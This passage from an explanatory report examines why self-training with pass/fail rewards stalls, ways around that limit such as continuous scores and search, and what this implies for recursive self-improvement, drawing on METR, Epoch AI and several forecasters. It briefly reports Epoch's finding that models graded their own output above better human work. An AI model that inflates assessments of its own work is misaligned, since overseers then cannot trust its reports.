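Every forecast in this section assumes that the conditions of the run stay the same. Khatri and colleagues state this in their formula, which they label as applying to a "fixed model and training data". Developers often change the conditions precisely because progress has slowed:

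| Change | What happens to the forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New problems | The spread of difficulty changes, so mixed groups may become common again | Ring-Zero improved further after a switch to harder problems |
| Different rewards | Attempts that used to score the same may now differ | Partial credit started progress on the DELTA puzzles |
| More rollouts | Rare successes turn up more often in each group | BroRL restarted a stalled run by going from 16 to 512 rollouts |
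| A stronger starting model | Pass rates rise before training begins | A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL model with a sixth of its training compute |
| A less accurate verifier | Learning slows or reverses | J falls towards zero or below it |

Technical details can change a fitted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised theirs from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which reduced small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. Changing the update formula, using larger batches and allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling. After they combined the best choices, undoing any one of them usually made little difference to the ceiling, though it often made training less efficient. The ceiling of a poorly tuned run is therefore weak evidence of what the model could learn.

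### Telling a plateau from a limit

A plateau on a fixed set of problems shows that one model has stopped improving under one set of conditions. A limit on the method would be a much stronger finding, since no choice of problems, rollouts or settings could then restart progress without outside help. The training groups can help show which explanation is more likely.

If most groups are entirely correct, the model has little left to learn from the problem set, and the obvious response is to add harder problems. Khatri and colleagues found that permanently removing problems with a pass rate of at least 90% raised the fitted ceiling of their early recipe. If most groups are entirely wrong, the set probably has a gap in difficulty, or the remaining problems need something the model lacks. If many groups are mixed and the score is still flat, the cause is more likely to be forgetting, poor settings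 or limited capacity. Du and colleagues, for example, restarted a stalled run by stopping their schedule from shrinking the learning rate.

The two-cluster example would be harder to diagnose. Halfway across the 16-point gap, nearly every group of easy problems is all correct and nearly every group of hard ones is all wrong. Waiting would be a poor test because the score might not move for hundreds of units even if the model were still improving.

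Adding problems midway between the clusters would be a much quicker test. If they made up a third of the set, the share of mixed groups would rise from 0.27% to 33%. If all the problems relied on one shared ability, the pass rate on the hard problems would rise from 0.03% to 1.8% within about 23 units. If the new problems needed a separate skill, the model would learn them just as readily, but its pass rate on the hard problems would not change.

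## What the limit means for recursive self-improvement

Developers restart a stalled training run by changing, for example, the problems, the reward or the software. People have always found these changes, and AI systems now help. A limit on what one run can teach a model would therefore slow recursive self-improvement only if AI systems couldn't find ways around it.

### Two loops that share a name

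A self-training loop changes only a model's parameters. People choose the problems, the verifier and the algorithm before it starts. In a second kind of loop, AI systems do AI research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting changes to the next model, which then does the research better. These changes can include a new self-training loop.

According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to improving a model, and others only when AI does the whole job without people. The first has happened for several years, since developers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next, but the second has not happened yet. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development,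 where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the research loop into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, although experiments also need computing power.
3. More effort produces better models.

The limit on self-training affects the first stage most directly. If training improves a model only on tasks it sometimes completes, a better model might supply far more of some kinds of labour, such as debugging, but no more of others. The limit also affects the third stage, because self-training is one way research produces better models.

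But the research loop can also raise the limit. For example, Khatri and colleagues raised a run's predicted ceiling by using more precise arithmetic in one layer of the model. An AI system could find a fix like that without solving any of the problems the run had stalled on.

### Research goals with no success to reward

To train a model to do research, a developer needs a way to score its attempts. The available scores vary a lot between goals.

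| Research goal | What a program can score | If every attempt misses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Make a training program twice as fast | Running time | Faster attempts still score higher |
| Halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given quality | The computing power used | Better attempts still score higher, but each needs a training run |
| Prove a given theorem | Whether a proof checker accepts the proof | All attempts score zero |
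| Choose a question worth a year's research | Nothing until much later | There are no scores to compare |

Earlier sections examined cases like the theorem, where the verifier works perfectly but has no success to reward. With the research question, a model might often choose good questions, but no program could identify them. The model has nothing to learn from in either case, but more attempts or easier practice problems would help only with the theorem.

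If each attempt at a problem takes a lot of compute, a model may have no successes to learn from, just as when the problem is too hard. The study by Khatri and colleagues used about 400,000 GPU hours in total. If every attempt at a research goal took a training run of 16,000 GPU hours, that much compute would allow 25 attempts, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 78% chance of failing all of them. A model could practise on much smaller experiments instead, but this works only if what it learns also applies to full-size runs. Davidson considers it possible that many useful algorithms show their benefits only in large training runs.

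### Ways around the limit

A continuous score provides a training signal even when every attempt falls far short of the goal. Suppose a model tries four times to double the speed of a program, and its versions run at 0.98, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 times the original speed. A pass/fail reward would be zero for all four. If the reward is the speed itself, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39.

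GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same if the speeds were spread a hundred times as widely. Tiny improvements therefore count as much as large ones. This helps if they are real, but if they come from random variation in running time, the model learns just as strongly from noise. Small improvements may also lead away from the goal. For example, a completely different algorithm might be four times as fast once finished, but slower than the original in every unfinished version.

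Search at run time is another way around the limit. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a theorem would rarely learn from it in training. But someone who only wants a proof can have the model make 10,000 attempts and use a proof checker to find one that works. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.995%.

Search takes far fewer attempts when a program can check parts of a solution. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, and the model proves each one in 1% of its attempts. If it has to prove all 20 in the same attempt, it will succeed about once in 10^40 attempts. If a checker marks each lemma separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per lemma, or 2,000 in all. This assumes the model already has the right list of lemmas, and finding that list may be the hardest part.

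A model can train on solutions found by a search, as the Hex program did with the moves its search found. A model combined with a search can therefore produce training data for problems the model would practically never solve in one attempt.

New tools, human ideas and new base models (the pretrained models that self-training starts from) also raise pass rates, and they come from outside the self-training loop. Computer algebra software can make an unreliable step reliable. A researcher can suggest a method that the model would never have tried. A base model with better pretraining may sometimes solve problems that the old one always failed. Whether improvement could continue without people depends on whether AI systems can provide the tools, ideas and base models too.

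### What the 2026 proofs show

In November 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean. The theorem shows that computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed, was also found with AI that month.

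An OpenAI model had already solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It took 88 hours, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that even sceptical computer scientists once said it would be time to panic when AI solved such problems.

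These results show that models can solve problems that no person has solved. They are weaker evidence on whether a self-training loop can learn from problems that the model itself never solves, because a problem that no mathematician has solved may still have a pass rate above zero for a particular model. If that model's pass rate was one in 5,000, a large search would probably find the proof.

A model can get a pass/fail reward for a problem only after solving it, so when a model first proved VP ≠ VNP, no verifier had rewarded it for proving that theorem. It must have used what it had learned from pretraining, from other problems or from lemmas it proved along the way. The proofs are strong evidence that skills carry over from solved problems to unsolved ones, at least in mathematics and in the largest models. The small models in earlier sections showed a much less impressive form of carry-over.

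The 88 hours also suggest a long search at run time. It is unclear from this figure how much of the success came from search and how much from training, or whether the model's parameters changed during that time. Search and training can overlap, since AlphaProof trains on variants of a theorem while trying to prove it.

To separate these explanations, a company would have to publish several things about a proof:

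- which related problems the model had trained on, and whether the theorem or its variants were among them
- how many attempts the search made, and how many found a proof
- what ideas people contributed
- how the base model performed with the same search

The last of these would test the sharpening view. If the base model also found the proof but needed ten times as many attempts, training would mainly have reduced the number of attempts needed. If the base model still failed with a thousand times as many attempts, it would be hard to defend the claim that the ability was already there.

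### Work that is hard to check

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody has seen before. Most research has no such check. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. The group reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model completed any task to the standard the group expects of its employees.

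OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They did better on other tasks, and two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would.

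If only work as good as an employee's were rewarded, these models would have received no reward on any task. But scores such as 65% and 82% show that grades differ between attempts, so they could in principle provide a training signal. The obstacle is the time grading takes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts, and grading them by hand at an hour each would take about 2,700 years of full-time work.

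The models could grade the work instead, but Epoch found that they rated their own output above better human work. A loop that used such grades as rewards would train a model to keep doing what it already does. Majority voting had a similar flaw in the loops that Shafayat and colleagues studied.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from summer 2026 that found comparable weaknesses in AI research itself. The researchers gave AI agents the research questions from papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the researchers then graded their work. The agents handled much of the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is partly a failure of judgment, and it is hard to write a verifier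 that rewards giving up at the right moment.

### Three sceptics and their reasons

Salvaggio's scepticism comes closest to the limit on self-training. Salvaggio argues that recent gains are concentrated in tasks with checkable answers because RLVR trains models for exactly those tasks. Salvaggio accepts that AI has become much better at writing code, which is one of these tasks, but doubts that this provides the other abilities self-improvement requires. Salvaggio also expects copies of one model to converge on similar ideas when they work without outside direction.

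Salvaggio is mostly concerned with missing verifiers, but the limit in earlier sections applies even when the verifier is perfect. The 2026 proofs therefore do little to answer Salvaggio's argument. The worry about convergence is closer to the sharpening view, because self-training often makes a model's attempts less varied. SELF and BBG show that training need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, so convergence may be a flaw of common methods that better ones can fix.

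The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects self-improvement to be real but "lossy". In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each generation brings larger improvements than the last and friction doesn't build up. He expects friction to undermine this loop and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert argues in part that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can lower a single measure, such as a model's error on held-out text, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. In Epoch's test, two models with similar benchmark results differed by 17 points on real work, which supports the distinction between scores and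 usefulness.

This part of the argument assumes that getting better at narrow tasks helps only a little with broad ones, an assumption the views in earlier sections partly share. It doesn't require any problem to have a pass rate of zero. Lambert also appeals to a "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. That would slow progress even if models could learn from every problem they failed.

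In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Ramez Naam argues against an intelligence explosion, mainly because of diminishing returns. Naam argues that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the current pace. Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration, but still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

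A simplified calculation shows what "sustain itself" means. Suppose each unit of progress from other sources helps AI researchers enough to produce r further units, which in turn produce r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to reach r = 1, then r is currently between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to progress from other sources. A perfect method for training on unsolved problems would change this conclusion only if it raised r.

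### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

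Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

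Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. Readers therefore can't examine the evidence most relevant to Naam's argument.

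The simplified calculation can still use METR's estimates. If progress has doubled and a fifth of the increase has causes other than AI, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This gives r = 0.4, which is at least twice the value implied by Naam's estimate but still too low for the loop to sustain itself. However, r could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

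Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labour a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If the two contributed equally before, better methods alone would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed twice as much as larger runs, they would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.
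2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra allows for speed-ups of 2 to 3, which require 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so by now the figure may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra thinks simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. The same calculation also supports the sceptics, because it means that ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, and labour must keep growing faster just to maintain the new pace.

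The assessment also covers only well-specified tasks, the ones verifiers can score and self-training can improve. It therefore can't show that models are getting better at the judgment Salvaggio and Lambert consider essential. It does show that progress on these tasks has sped up despite any parts of research AI still does badly.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's own AI research from start to finish. It says that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

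A month later, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly doing well again?", 2026) reported that DeepMind's new chief credited recursive self-improvement. The two statements may be based on different definitions, since AI can contribute to many improvements in a model without making the whole research process noticeably faster. DeepMind may also be behind Anthropic in its use of AI, or less thorough in measuring the effect.

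### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Patel's essay explains why someone might expect progress in mathematics to spread to AI research. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel concedes that AI has progressed more on mathematical problems with clear tests, such as finding counterexamples, than on developing new theories, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. Persistence and wide knowledge might be enough to find many such methods. Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers might have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

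If this is right, much of AI research belongs in the first two rows of the table of research goals, where even failed attempts receive useful scores, and the limit on pass/fail training would seldom apply. The argument is weak where it assumes that a good score means a good model, which Lambert disputes. Large experiments are also much more expensive to check than proofs. Patel acknowledges in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

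Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by Patel, Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the other participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027.

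Progress can be very fast even if full automation is a long way off. Suppose 80% of the time in a research project goes on work that a program can check and 20% on judgment that only people can supply. If AI does the checkable work ten times as fast, the project takes 28% of its original time, so it runs 3.6 times as fast. Even if the checkable work took no time, the project would run only five times as fast.

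### Claims of open-ended improvement

Anyone who claims that a model can improve without end by training on its own answers has to explain where its next successes will come from. If the set of problems is fixed and the reward is pass/fail, new successes eventually run out, because the model either solves every problem or can't solve the ones that remain. Rising scores don't show that a model has escaped this limit, since scores also rise when training only makes it more reliable at producing solutions it already sometimes found.

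Claims about AI research as a whole are harder to test this way, because the systems doing the research can change the problems, the rewards and the base model. Self-training experiments don't show how well AI systems can make those changes. SOAR's teacher could write useful practice problems for a small model, but it needed real problems with known answers to tell which practice problems helped. An AI system working on an unsolved research problem might have no equivalent check.

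It is also unclear whether practice on checkable tasks improves judgment on tasks that can't be checked. If it does, the share of research that only people can do will shrink. In the example, a drop in that share from 20% to 5% would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 to 20 times. Repeating Epoch's test with new tasks on each new generation of models would show whether this is happening. If benchmark scores kept rising quickly while the hand-graded results stayed flat, the work that only people can do would increasingly limit the pace of AI research.
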